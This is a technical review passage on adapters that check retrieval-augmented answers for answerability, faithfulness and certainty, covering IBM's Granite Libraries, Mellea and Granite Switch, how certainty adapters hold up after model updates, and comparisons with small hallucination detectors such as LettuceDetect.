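Danilevsky and colleagues measured one combination of functions in full, using Granite 3.2 8B. Both functions run before generation:

1. The rewriting adapter turns "And does it cover limescale?" into "Does the kettle's warranty cover limescale damage?"
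2. A search system retrieves five passages for the rewritten question.
3. The answerability adapter reads the conversation and the passages. If its verdict is "unanswerable", the software replies "I don't know the answer" and skips generation.
4. Otherwise, the base model writes an answer from the original conversation and the passages.

To evaluate the whole pipeline, the team defined a joint answerability-faithfulness score. For one question it is

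- 1, if the passages can't answer the question and the system declines;
- *F*, if the passages can answer it and the system does, where *F* is the faithfulness of the answer;
- 0 in all other cases.

*F* comes from RAGAS, an automatic measure in which a language model checks what share of an answer's claims the passages support. Suppose the shop's assistant gives a warranty period with 90% of its claims supported, correctly declines a question about limescale, and invents a repair price. It scores 0.9, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.63. The published results are multiplied by 100:

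| Pipeline | F1, unanswerable | F1, answerable | Answerable questions answered | Faithfulness | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither function | 14 | 76 | 505 | 75 | 50 |
| Rewriting | 12 | 82 | 578 | 78 | 57 |
| Answerability | 47 | 77 | 455 | 70 | 57 |
| Both | 42 | 82 | 530 | 73 | 61 |

The written answers were slightly more faithful with the answerability check, even though the average faithfulness score fell from 75 to 70. That average covers every question the passages could answer and counts a refusal as zero. The system refused 12% of these questions with the check and 3% without it. Dividing by the share answered gives the written answers a score of about 80 (70 / 0.88) with the check and about 77 (75 / 0.97) without it. Danilevsky and colleagues in one place describe the average as covering written answers only, but their joint scores are consistent only if refusals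 count as zero.

The published rates imply that about 520 of the questions were answerable from the passages and about 320 were not. With the check, the system correctly declined about 119 of the unanswerable questions instead of 26, but it answered 50 fewer of the answerable ones. The 50 lost answers would have added only about 26 points to the total, so on average roughly half their claims had support. The adapter's false alarms seem to have been mostly on questions that the base model would have answered poorly.

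The best pipeline has a joint score of 61. A system that declined every question would score about 38, and one that declined exactly the questions it should, and answered the rest as faithfully as the base model, would score about 86. The best pipeline is closer to the lower figure mainly because it still answers most of the questions it should decline.

The joint score treats an invented answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. A shop that must honour its assistant's promises would penalise invented answers more. If an invented answer to an unanswerable question lost a point instead of scoring zero, the pipeline with neither function would score about 15 and the one with the answerability check about 33. The check's advantage would grow from 7 points to 18.

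The gains from the two functions also overlap. Each adds 7 points alone, but together they add 11 instead of 14. Better searches make more questions answerable, so the answerability adapter has fewer unanswerable ones to catch. Danilevsky and colleagues recommend measuring each function both alone and in combination, because testing only the complete pipeline would not reveal the overlap.

### Benchmark accuracy and behaviour in a pipeline

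On the standard MT-RAG test, the Granite 3.2 adapter recognised 89% of unanswerable questions, but only 37% in the pipeline. The passages a search system picks are usually on topic, which may make it harder to detect that the answer is missing.

IBM repeated the pipeline test, without query rewriting, for two Granite 3.3 models:

| | 2B, no adapter | 2B, adapter | 8B, no adapter | 8B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
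| Unanswerable questions declined | 7% | 37% | 10% | 60% |
| Answerable questions answered | 99% | 89% | 99% | 86% |
| Joint score | 48 | 56 | 49 | 62 |

The two adapters differ by 0.2 points in accuracy on the standard test, but in the pipeline the larger model declined to answer 60% of the unanswerable questions and the smaller one 37%. A stable interface lets a developer swap one for the other without rewriting code, but the swap could let through many more invented answers. The developer therefore has to repeat the pipeline test with the shop's own documents after each swap.

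### When certainty and faithfulness conflict

Checks that run after generation can give scores that seem to contradict each other. Suppose the kettle answer gets a certainty of 85%, while the faithfulness adapter gives 0.9–1.0 to the sentence about 24 months and 0.0–0.1 to the one about limescale. Several situations would produce these scores:

- The certainty score covers the whole answer and mostly reflects the 24 months.
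- The full terms do cover limescale, but the search missed them.
- The base model learned the terms in training, and no document in the shop's collection contains them.
- The base model is confidently wrong.
- The faithfulness adapter has made a mistake, perhaps because the support is spread over two passages.

The software can rule out the first by asking about limescale separately and scoring that answer alone. Searching again with the limescale question then helps with most of the others. If the search finds terms that cover limescale, the base model can rewrite the answer with a source. If it finds terms that exclude limescale, the certainty was misplaced. If it finds nothing, the shop should delete the sentence or tell the customer that its documents don't cover the point. A general-purpose assistant might reasonably keep the sentence and mark it as unsourced.

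Passing the question to a larger model would help little here, because it would have the same two passages. A larger model is more useful when the passages contain the answer but it is hard to work out, for example when a repair restarts the warranty and the customer asks for the new end date. The answerability verdict would then be "answerable" and the certainty would be low.

The scores can also conflict the other way, with high faithfulness and low certainty. If the passage comes from an old leaflet that gives the term as 24 months, but the base model learned that it is now 36, the answer "24 months" might get a faithfulness score near 1 and a certainty of 35%. This could alert the shop to an outdated document, but the model's own knowledge could also be out of date, so someone has to check the leaflet's date.

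Danilevsky and colleagues mention another conflict, where the answerability adapter marks a question as unanswerable but the citation adapter finds plenty of support for the answer. The kettle question could cause this because it has two parts and the passages answer only one. A system that declines the whole question would withhold the answer of 24 months, which the shop's documents clearly support. Splitting the question before checking answerability would avoid that.

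They tested only the first two actions in this table:

| Action | Trigger | Evidence from their paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the question before searching | Any question | Joint score rises from 50 to 57 |
| Decline before generation | "Unanswerable" | Joint score rises from 50 to 57 |
| Search again | "Unanswerable" | Suggestion only |
| Pass the question to a larger model | Low certainty | Suggestion only |
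| Withhold the answer | Low certainty | Suggestion only |
| Write several answers and discard the worst | Low certainty or faithfulness | Suggestion only |

Niu and colleagues chose between two answers on RAGTruth, and their results give some support for discarding the worst answers, but they used a separate fine-tuned detector. None of these results shows how to combine certainty and faithfulness in one decision.

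Declining to answer whenever any check fails is simple, but it loses more good answers than a single check would. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and their errors are independent, the system loses 27% of its good answers. A developer could keep some of these by responding differently to each check, such as declining when the result is "unanswerable" but only deleting a sentence when its faithfulness is low.

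### The Granite Libraries and Mellea

In March 2026, IBM released three collections of adapters, the Granite Libraries, together with version 0.4.0 of Mellea, its open-source Python library for building programs around language models. The first adapters were for Granite 4.0 Micro. IBM later added versions for the Granite 4.1 models with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* now lists a newer generation of base models.

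The Core Library contains the certainty adapter, a requirement checker and a context-attribution adapter. The requirement checker decides whether an answer meets conditions the developer has written, such as "Use a professional tone". The context-attribution adapter predicts which sentences in the documents or earlier conversation influenced each sentence of the answer, which could help explain why scores conflict. If the customer had written "I heard limescale is covered", the adapter might trace the unsupported claim to that message.

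The RAG Library contains the faithfulness, answerability, query-rewriting and citation adapters, and one that asks the customer to clarify a vague question. The version for Granite 4.0 Micro that cguna describes in *Granite RAG Library* also has an adapter that labels a single passage as relevant, partly relevant, irrelevant or likely to mislead the base model. The Guardian Library covers safety and company policies. One of its adapters detects factual errors by comparing an answer with supplied sources, and another corrects them.

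Mellea lets a program call each adapter as a Python function. It inserts the text that activates the adapter and uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required output format. If the format allowed only one digit, the certainty adapter could not have produced the "85.75%" in the vLLM example. IBM Research calls the result a "reliable, deterministic programming function". That description fits the output's format, but the verdict can still be wrong. Constrained decoding may also hide signs that an adapter is malfunctioning, because it forces the output to look like a normal score.

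Mellea can also use a checker to control generation, in a cycle that IBM Research's *What's New in Mellea 0.4.0 + Granite Libraries Release* calls "instruct-validate-repair". The program gives the base model an instruction and a list of requirements, checks the draft against them, and has the model try again if the draft fails. In *Granite Switch 4.1 8B*, an online demonstration, the requirement checker examines each draft, and the certainty adapter and a safety adapter then judge only the final answer. Drafts are generated with some randomness, so a second attempt can differ from the first, but the checkers always choose their most probable output.

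The cycle works well if the base model often writes a good answer and the checker can recognise it. Retrying is riskier when no good answer is possible. Suppose the passages don't mention limescale, the base model invents terms in every draft, and the checker wrongly accepts 20% of such drafts. A single draft has a 20% chance of reaching the customer, but with up to five drafts and independent errors, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Running the answerability check first would prevent many of these retries. A low limit on drafts would also help, as long as the program declines to answer at the limit instead of using the last draft.

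### One checkpoint with twelve adapters

Granite Switch, which IBM released as a preview on 5 May 2026, combines a base model and its adapters in one checkpoint (the files from which a server loads a model). IBM's model card, which antonpuz reposted as *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview*, lists twelve adapters from the three libraries, but developers can choose a different set. The composing program downloads the base model, adds the chosen adapters, using activated versions where possible, and gives each adapter its own control token.

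When the shop's software requests an answerability check, the chat template inserts the control token for that adapter. An extra attention layer at the start of the model detects the token and assigns an adapter number to every position in the text. Positions before the token get 0, which means no adapter, and later ones get the answerability adapter's number. The later layers then apply the matching adapter's update at each position, as they would for any activated adapter. Attention suits this task because each new token has access to the control token, however long the adapter's output becomes. Since the switch is part of the model, the server no longer has to search the prompt for an invocation sequence, and the adapters can still reuse the base model's cache.

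Each adapter reads earlier text only through the base model's keys and values. If a certainty score such as "65%" stays in the conversation, a later check can read that text but not the certainty adapter's internal states. Teams can therefore train and update adapters separately. According to the model card, developers can combine them "without accuracy loss".

This holds for a single adapter given the same input, but a pipeline changes the inputs. In Danilevsky and colleagues' test, query rewriting and answerability never shared internal states, but rewriting changed the passages, and the answerability adapter's F1 on unanswerable questions fell from 47 to 42. The card advises developers to test the adapters on their own tasks before using them with customers.

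### A model that chooses its own adapters

In all these pipelines, a developer decides which adapter runs and when. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (Ge, 2026), the model selects which adapter to run and when. Those adapters taught skills rather than evaluating answers, but the switching problem is similar.

Ge invented two formats by swapping symbols in existing ones. Fauxjson is JSON with its punctuation exchanged, and Fauxthon is Python with its keywords and symbols exchanged. One adapter learned each format. In every task, the model had to convert a data file into JSON or Fauxjson, then write a program in Python or Fauxthon to process it. The base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, could call a tool to select either adapter or neither, and saw one short example of how to use it. There were 50 tasks for each of the four combinations of formats:

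| Set-up | Tasks solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Base model only | 64 |
| Fauxthon adapter throughout | 30 |
| Fauxjson adapter throughout | 0 |
| One adapter trained on both formats | 0 |
| Adapters called as separate subagents | 59 |
| Fixed rule based on the file type | 101 |
| Model chooses | 116 |

The adapter trained on both formats performed best when tested on each format separately, but it had lost the ability to handle ordinary Python and JSON and failed every complete task. This supports Greenewald and colleagues' argument for separate adapters that the system can switch off.

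The model's lead over the fixed rule came entirely from tasks that combined Fauxjson with ordinary Python, where the model solved 37 and the rule solved 18. The model also used the Fauxjson adapter when writing the Python program, which helped but was not allowed under the rule. On tasks with both invented formats, the model solved 4 and the rule solved 8. The model would have solved about 22 if its success rates on the separate formats had carried over.

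Ge tested one base model with two adapters, trained each adapter once and made one attempt per task. The tasks were deliberately artificial, and the file-type rule may not have been the best. Choosing among the twelve adapters in Granite Switch could be much harder.

Evaluators raise a further difficulty, because a model that is confidently wrong about limescale is unlikely to request a check. A certainty check with an activated adapter takes only a few tokens, so the shop can run it after every answer. Letting the model choose would matter more for steps that take more time or computation, such as another search or a call to a larger model, and Ge's results offer some hope that a model could learn when those are worthwhile.

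## Certainty scores when the model changes, 2026

A certainty adapter learns how often one version of a model is right. When the developer trains the model further, the model learns new facts, and both its success rate and the internal states that the adapter reads change. A pattern that used to indicate a likely mistake may then indicate something else. Suppose the shop's base model used to answer "12 months" to the kettle question and answers "24 months" after an update. If the updated model's matrices have kept their shapes, the old adapter still attaches and produces a percentage, but that percentage may describe the old version.

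*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, which appeared in September 2026, tests how well certainty scores survive such changes.

### Versions from a single training run

The researchers used checkpoints of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Marin, with 8 billion. Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that some open developers save and publish during training. For Olmo, the researchers trained adapters on checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pre-training and tested them on checkpoints from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained on the first three of six checkpoints and tested on the last three. The checkpoints differ a good deal. The smaller Olmo answered 51.9% of trivia questions correctly at the 10% checkpoint and 65.6% at the end.

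Each version answered about 5,000 training questions and 5,000 test questions from TriviaQA, and as many from the quiz show Jeopardy. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. To apply an old adapter to a later version, the team attached its matrices to the new weights without changing them. The later version then wrote its own answers and scored them with the old adapter. The team compared these scores with four others:

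- An adapter trained on graded answers from the later versions shows what retraining would achieve.
- Self-consistency needs no training. It adds up the probabilities the model gives to differently worded answers with the same meaning, using the ten candidates from a search for probable answers.
- A fixed score for each version, rising from 0 for the earliest tested to 1 for the latest, shows how far a method could get by assuming that newer is better.
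- A version of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to judge other models' answers reads only the question and the answer.

### Averaging over ten digits

The adapter has rank 8 and modifies every linear layer. Its prompt contains the question and the answer and asks for a confidence from 0 to 9. Software then reads the probability *P(d)* of each digit *d* and averages the digits, much as in *ConfTuner*:

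certainty = (1/9) Σ d · P(d)

Suppose the adapter gives these probabilities for two of the shop's answers:

| Answer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most probable digit | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty period | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 7 | 7.1/9 = 79% |
| Address for claims | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0% | 7 | 6.2/9 = 69% |

An adapter that writes one digit would give both answers a 7, or 78% on this scale, so the software couldn't pick out the safer one. The average puts the first answer ten points ahead. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares the two readings on the same reasoning models. The average had a higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.059. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) extends the idea to two-digit percentages by averaging the tens and the units separately, which still takes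 only one call to the model.

The average also simplifies training because it changes smoothly with the digit probabilities, so the team could use the binary cross-entropy between the average and the grade as the loss. If the answer about the warranty period is correct, the loss is −ln 0.79, or 0.24, and moving probability from the digit 6 to the digit 8 reduces it. Like *ConfTuner*, the method therefore needs only right-or-wrong grades and no probe.

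However, this loss depends only on the average. A certainty of 50% could come from equal probabilities for the digits 4 and 5, or for 0 and 9. In the second case, software that read a single written digit would get either 0% or 100%, so a developer should calculate the score from the average, as in training.

### How the old adapters performed

The table covers all test questions. The team calculated ECE with a smoothed method instead of ten bands.

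| Model and test | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, old adapter | AUROC, retrained | ECE, old adapter | ECE, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Olmo 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.834 | 0.901 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 | 0.834 | 0.890 | 0.129 | 0.027 |
| Olmo 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
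| Olmo 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 | 0.860 | 0.894 | 0.063 | 0.029 |

On the smaller Olmo, the old adapter did almost as well as a retrained one. On the other two models, it still ranked answers usefully, but its ECE was two to five times that of a retrained adapter.

Much of the adapter's calibration error for Marin on Jeopardy seems to come from the model's changed internal states rather than its new knowledge. Average accuracy was 79.8% for the three training versions and 84.2% for the three test versions. An adapter that was calibrated on the old versions and missed the whole improvement would give scores only about four points too low on average, yet the ECE was 13 points. In a control experiment, the team reused the last training version's scores for its own answers, unchanged, for the later versions. These outdated scores had an ECE of about seven points, so they were better calibrated than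 the scores from running the adapter on the new versions.

Self-consistency ranked answers about as well as a retrained adapter. Its ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07, and a correction the team fitted on the earlier versions brought it below 0.03. For short factual answers, self-consistency may be the safer choice for an operator who updates a model often. But it requires searching for ten candidate answers to every question, which is much more work than reading one digit.

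### Questions on which the versions differ

Results over all questions are little help in judging whether a score changes with the model's knowledge, because successive versions mostly get the same questions right. Even the reused scores in the control experiment had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84. The researchers therefore built contrast sets, which contain only questions that one version gets right and another gets wrong. For the 40% and 100% versions of the smaller Olmo, the contrast set contained 753 of the 4,960 trivia questions. The later version answered 527 of these correctly, and the earlier version answered the other 226 correctly.

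A score that reflects only the difficulty of the question is useless here, because the question is the same for both versions. Exactly one answer in each pair is correct, so the team also adjusted the two scores to add up to one:

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Scores of 80% and 60%, for example, become 0.32/0.44 and 0.12/0.44, or 73% and 27%. The table gives AUROC on these sets:

| Model and test | Fixed score per version | Self-consistency | Old adapter | Retrained |
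|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, TriviaQA | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Olmo 7B, Jeopardy | 0.633 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.840 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.735 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 32B, TriviaQA | 0.712 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.827 |
| Olmo 32B, Jeopardy | 0.653 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 |

Retraining gave the best result in every row. On TriviaQA with the larger Olmo, the old adapter did worse than trusting the newer version more. Self-consistency had nearly matched retraining over all questions but fell behind on these. The difference matters most to a company that updates its model to teach it new facts, since it wants the score to change on these questions.

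The old model can also check the new model's answers. When the last training version scored the later versions' answers with its own adapter, it beat the old adapter run on the new model in three of the six rows. On Marin's Jeopardy questions, it reached 0.843 compared with 0.759. But the operator would have to keep a second model in memory, and a fixed checker eventually becomes weaker than the models it checks. The trained Qwen3-8B matched the retrained adapter on the smaller Olmo's contrast sets but scored lower on the two stronger models, where Qwen3-8B more often could not answer the questions correctly itself.

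Training one adapter on several versions at once helped where transfer was poor. On Marin's Jeopardy contrast sets, AUROC was 0.562 for an adapter trained only on the last training version and 0.759 for one trained on all three. Training on several versions made no difference on TriviaQA with the smaller Olmo. An operator who keeps earlier versions and their graded answers could use them when the adapter next needs training.

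### Why the output layer matters

A model's output layer turns the final internal state into a score for every possible token. The team left this layer unchanged in each version. In early experiments, they found that this was crucial for transfer to later versions. The alternative was to train a separate scoring layer and carry it over.

They don't explain why, but a simple case suggests a reason. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of the final state *h* with a vector *u* for that token. Suppose that further training rotates all the final states, so that *h* becomes *Rh*. The model still has to predict words, so its token vectors must rotate with the states. The digits then keep their scores, because (*Ru*) · (*Rh*) equals *u* · *h*. A separate scoring layer *w* doesn't rotate, so its scores can change. If *w* is (1, 0) and *h* is (3, 0), their dot product is 3, but after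 a rotation of 90 degrees *h* is (0, 3) and the dot product is 0.

Real training does more than rotate the states, and the adapter's matrices inside the model have no such protection. The matrices still worked surprisingly well on a model whose weights had changed greatly. The cosine similarity between the smaller Olmo's weights at 10% and 100% is only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction. IBM's certainty adapter also produces its digit through the model's existing output layer, so it should have the same advantage over the probe used to train it.

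### Newer and older versions

Adapters transferred much better to later versions of a model than to earlier ones. An adapter trained on the smaller Olmo 10% of the way through training had an AUROC of 0.860 on that version and 0.870 on the finished model. One trained on the finished model scored 0.885 there but only 0.671 on the 10% version. The researchers suggest that features which form early in training tend to persist, while an adapter trained late can rely on features that earlier versions lack. An operator who returns to an earlier version after a bad update should therefore restore the earlier adapter too.

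In another experiment, the team trained one adapter on two versions of the model, using true grades for the earlier version and random grades for the later one. The adapter's AUROC generally fell sharply on the later version but did not fall on the earlier one. Two adapters can thus perform equally well on the current model and very differently on the next, so an operator cannot predict from good results on the current model which adapter will keep working.

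### Teaching a model to report what a probe finds

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli (2026) worked on a different gap, between a model's internal states and the certainty it expresses. Cacioli tested eight instruction-tuned models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, school mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). In seven of the eight, a linear probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88. The models' stated certainty averaged about 95–99%, which leaves little room to tell right answers from wrong ones.

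Like IBM, Cacioli used the probe's scores as training targets for a LoRA adapter. The adapter changes the matrices that produce keys and attention outputs, and the three feed-forward matrices in each layer. It does not change the query, value and output layers. Cacioli also read the probabilities of the confidence tokens directly and found that this worked even where the written certainty failed.

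In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated certainty recovered between 91% and 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B, over six training runs each. A 70-billion-parameter model needed training in two stages and closed only 66% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.797. On GSM8K, the token probabilities did better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.862. The scores generalized to two other sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834.

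These results are mostly about ranking. The reported ECE of 0.042 came after Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to graded answers. An operator would have to repeat that fit for a new version of the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* aimed to improve calibration. Training on a probe's scores cut the ECE of Qwen3-14B from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual questions, with no correction afterwards. Neither the probe nor the trained model detected errors that the model made consistently, so an adapter trained this way would probably miss them too.

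The gap in ranking that Cacioli found doesn't appear on every set of questions. On the main test questions in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the probe and the model's stated probability both had an AUROC of about 0.76, although the probe was better calibrated. But on the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of the stated probability fell to 0.587, not far above chance.

To locate the adapter's effect, Cacioli copied internal states between the original and the trained model at the position where the model states its certainty. This transferred 91% of the effect in one direction and 89% in the other, while copying states from the middle of the question had no effect. The result is limited support for activated adapters, which change only the last few tokens, because the state at the last position already contains information from earlier tokens, whose keys this adapter had also changed.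 Switching the adapter off for the question and answer would be a more informative test. It would also keep the answers from changing, as about 17% of them did after training.

### When to retrain

Cacioli tested each model in a single version, so the study doesn't show how long such an adapter stays useful as the model changes. It does imply that retraining starts with the probe, because the probe is a separate layer fitted to one version's hidden states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that sampling answers at a higher temperature was enough to change which layer of Ministral was best for the probe. The graded answers also have to include plenty of wrong ones. The planned experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* left them out, so its targets had too little variety, and the later attempt put back 893 of 2,000 questions.

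The checkpoint study covers continued pre-training, but companies more often fine-tune or compress a finished model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested safety probes after both kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, mostly left the probes working, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that the type of update also matters when ordinary LoRA adapters are moved to changed versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

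Duan repaired every probe that needed it without new labels, by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a mapping between their internal states. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, neither of which measures calibration. The method suits a safety probe better than a certainty score, because changing the model can change whether its answer is correct but not whether a prompt contains private data.

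An operator therefore needs fresh grades after any update that changes what the model knows. With 1,000 graded answers spread evenly over ten bands, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03. A rise as large as Marin's on Jeopardy would be obvious in such a test, but a smaller one might not be. If only ECE has risen, refitting the temperature may be enough. If AUROC has also fallen, the operator may need a new adapter, which Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest could be trained on the same 1,000 answers. Grading takes most of the effort, so once the operator has the grades, it makes sense to retrain the adapter, holding some of the graded answers back for testing.

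Neither study tested activated adapters, faithfulness scores or answers based on retrieved passages. A faithfulness adapter might last longer than a certainty adapter, because new facts in the model don't change what a passage supports, but it would still have to work with changed internal states. A change of subject can also matter as much as a change of model version. On biomedical questions, the retrained quiz adapters in the checkpoint study lost most of their lead over the old ones, and both did badly.

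## Adapters compared with external judge models, 2025 to 2026

An operator who often updates the base model could avoid retraining an adapter by using a checker that doesn't depend on that model. A large external judge needs only a prompt, and a small dedicated detector reads the passages and the answer without using the base model's internal states. Comparisons often leave out a third alternative, asking the unmodified base model to check its own answer.

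### The base model with a written instruction

The base model can follow a written instruction at the end of the conversation, reusing its cache just as an activated adapter does, with no extra training. An adapter is therefore worth training only if it is more accurate than the prompted base model.

IBM has published one such comparison for its requirement checker, an adapter that judges whether an answer meets a developer's conditions. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, IBM Research reports that Granite 4.1 3B reached a balanced accuracy of 51% with a prompt and 84% with the adapter. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good answers that the checker passes and the share of bad answers that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. The prompted model barely beat guessing, while the adapter made it a fairly good checker. But this task doesn't test judgments of faithfulness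 or certainty, since a checker can decide whether an answer stays under 100 words without comparing it with a passage or judging whether it is true. The 3-billion-parameter model is also the smallest in its family, so a prompt may work better on the larger ones.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for faithfulness, but with probes instead of LoRA adapters. A frozen Qwen3 model reads the source, the question and another model's finished answer. The method reduces Qwen3's internal states at a middle layer to 64 numbers and summarizes its attention in another 64, which describe "sinks", the tokens that receive the most attention from the answer. A simple classifier then predicts from these 128 numbers whether the source supports the answer.

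For the prompted version, the team asked the same Qwen3 model for one word, True or False, and used its probability as the score. They tried four prompts, some with eight labelled examples, and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table gives AUROC on three benchmarks: the question-answering part of RAGTruth; HaluBench, which draws on six sources, including medical and financial ones; and TRIVIA+, which has much longer source texts.

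| Qwen3 model | RAGTruth, prompt | RAGTruth, probe | HaluBench, prompt | HaluBench, probe | TRIVIA+, prompt | TRIVIA+, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.469 | 0.866 | 0.473 | 0.814 | 0.495 | 0.796 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.857 | 0.510 | 0.846 | 0.433 | 0.792 |
| 4B | 0.769 | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.877 | 0.753 | 0.820 |
| 8B | 0.814 | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.881 | 0.752 | 0.824 |

The two smallest models did no better than guessing when prompted, yet their internal states contained nearly as much usable information as those of the largest. This is the best argument for training an evaluator on a small base model, and it is consistent with IBM's 51% figure. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.07. An operator with a 30-billion-parameter Granite model should therefore try prompting it before training an evaluator.

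The probes had an advantage that has little to do with checking sources. They were trained on between 2,263 and 4,206 labelled answers from the same benchmark they were tested on, so they could learn what a faulty answer there usually looks like. On RAGTruth, faulty answers tend to be longer, so answer length in characters alone gives an AUROC of 0.720. On the original HaluBench, a classifier that saw only the words of the answer reached 0.842, so Volodichev and colleagues removed most of the answers that caused this before running their tests. IBM's faithfulness adapter was trained on other data, so it can't have learned patterns specific to RAGTruth.

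### Citations compared with larger models

Training can also let a small model match a much larger one on a narrow task. Danilevsky and colleagues tested this with the citation adapter, which lists the passage sentences that support each sentence of an answer. They had Llama 3.1 70B write answers with citations, then removed the citations and had the adapter on Granite 3.2 8B add its own to the same answers. They scored both sets of citations. The ALCE benchmark requires only the right passage, while the LongBench-Cite benchmark requires the right place in a long text. The last four rows are parts of LongBench-Cite.

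| Test | F1, Llama 3.1 70B | F1, adapter |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| LongBench-Chat | 26.1 | 62.0 |
| MultifieldQA | 49.7 | 74.3 |
| HotpotQA | 30.2 | 65.4 |
| GovReport | 62.0 | 75.4 |

On ALCE, the adapter's citations were more often right (precision of 65.9 compared with 58.1), but it left out more needed citations (recall of 54.8 compared with 61.4). When Mixtral 8x22B wrote the answers, its own citations were slightly better than the adapter's (F1 of 62.3 compared with 61.0).

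The large gains on LongBench-Cite may come partly from the procedure. Llama had to write the answer and cite the text at the same time, from a prompt with one example. The adapter received a finished answer and a source whose sentences were already numbered. Llama might have done much better with the same input, and so might Granite without the adapter, but Danilevsky and colleagues tested neither.

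Citation is closer to faithfulness than the requirement check is. For the kettle answer, a good citation adapter would cite the first passage for the 24 months and nothing for the limescale. But a benchmark that rewards finding the right evidence doesn't measure how reliably an adapter detects that there is none.

### Small dedicated detectors

A small detector takes little compute to run, works with any answering model, including closed ones, and doesn't need retraining when the base model changes. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained one from ModernBERT, an encoder. Encoders don't generate text, and each token can draw on the tokens before and after it. The detector reads the passages, question and answer together and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. It groups neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a flagged span. In the kettle answer, it could flag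 "limescale damage" without flagging the rest of the sentence, which IBM's adapter can't do.

The larger version has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers per second on one GPU. Its F1 over all three RAGTruth tasks was 79.2, slightly above the 78.7 of the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, which is over 30 times as large. It was also better at locating the unsupported words, with an F1 of 58.9 compared with 52.7, though Kovács and Recski had to write their own scoring code for that test. RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, was the only checker in their comparison with a higher overall F1, at 83.9.

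LettuceDetect has to process the whole source, while an activated adapter can reuse the base model's cache, so which one needs less computation depends on the source's length. Ignoring attention, processing one token takes roughly one multiplication per parameter. If an activated faithfulness adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has to process 400 tokens because of the sentence tags and instruction, it needs about 3.2 trillion multiplications, however long the passages are. LettuceDetect would need as many for an input of about 8,000 tokens, which is close to ModernBERT's limit of 8,192. The inputs in RAGTruth average 801 tokens, and at that length the detector needs about a tenth as much computation as the adapter. The adapter therefore needs less computation than a small detector only when documents are long, although the detector takes up some memory of its own.

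Small detectors also need fewer human labels than LettuceDetect had. ZaandaTeika's *raghal-modernbert-large-en-v1* uses the same encoder and training answers, but a 120-billion-parameter open model marked the unsupported spans, and a second pass with a stricter prompt removed doubtful ones. Its F1 was 78.2 overall, one point below LettuceDetect's, and 66.7 on questions, compared with 70.2 for LettuceDetect. Both raghal scores may be slightly too high, because ZaandaTeika also used the test answers to decide when to stop training.

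These detectors are less accurate on unfamiliar material. ZaandaTeika compares three detectors built on the same encoder, and the one trained only on a different benchmark, PsiloQA, reached an F1 of 57.1 on RAGTruth. LettuceDetect scored lower than that detector on PsiloQA, with an average precision of 71.7 compared with 83.9. Accuracy on a team's own documents is therefore likely to be lower than the published figures suggest. Detectors are also covering more languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports that LettuceDetect supports seven, and adds Danish and Icelandic.

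### Large judges and cheap ones

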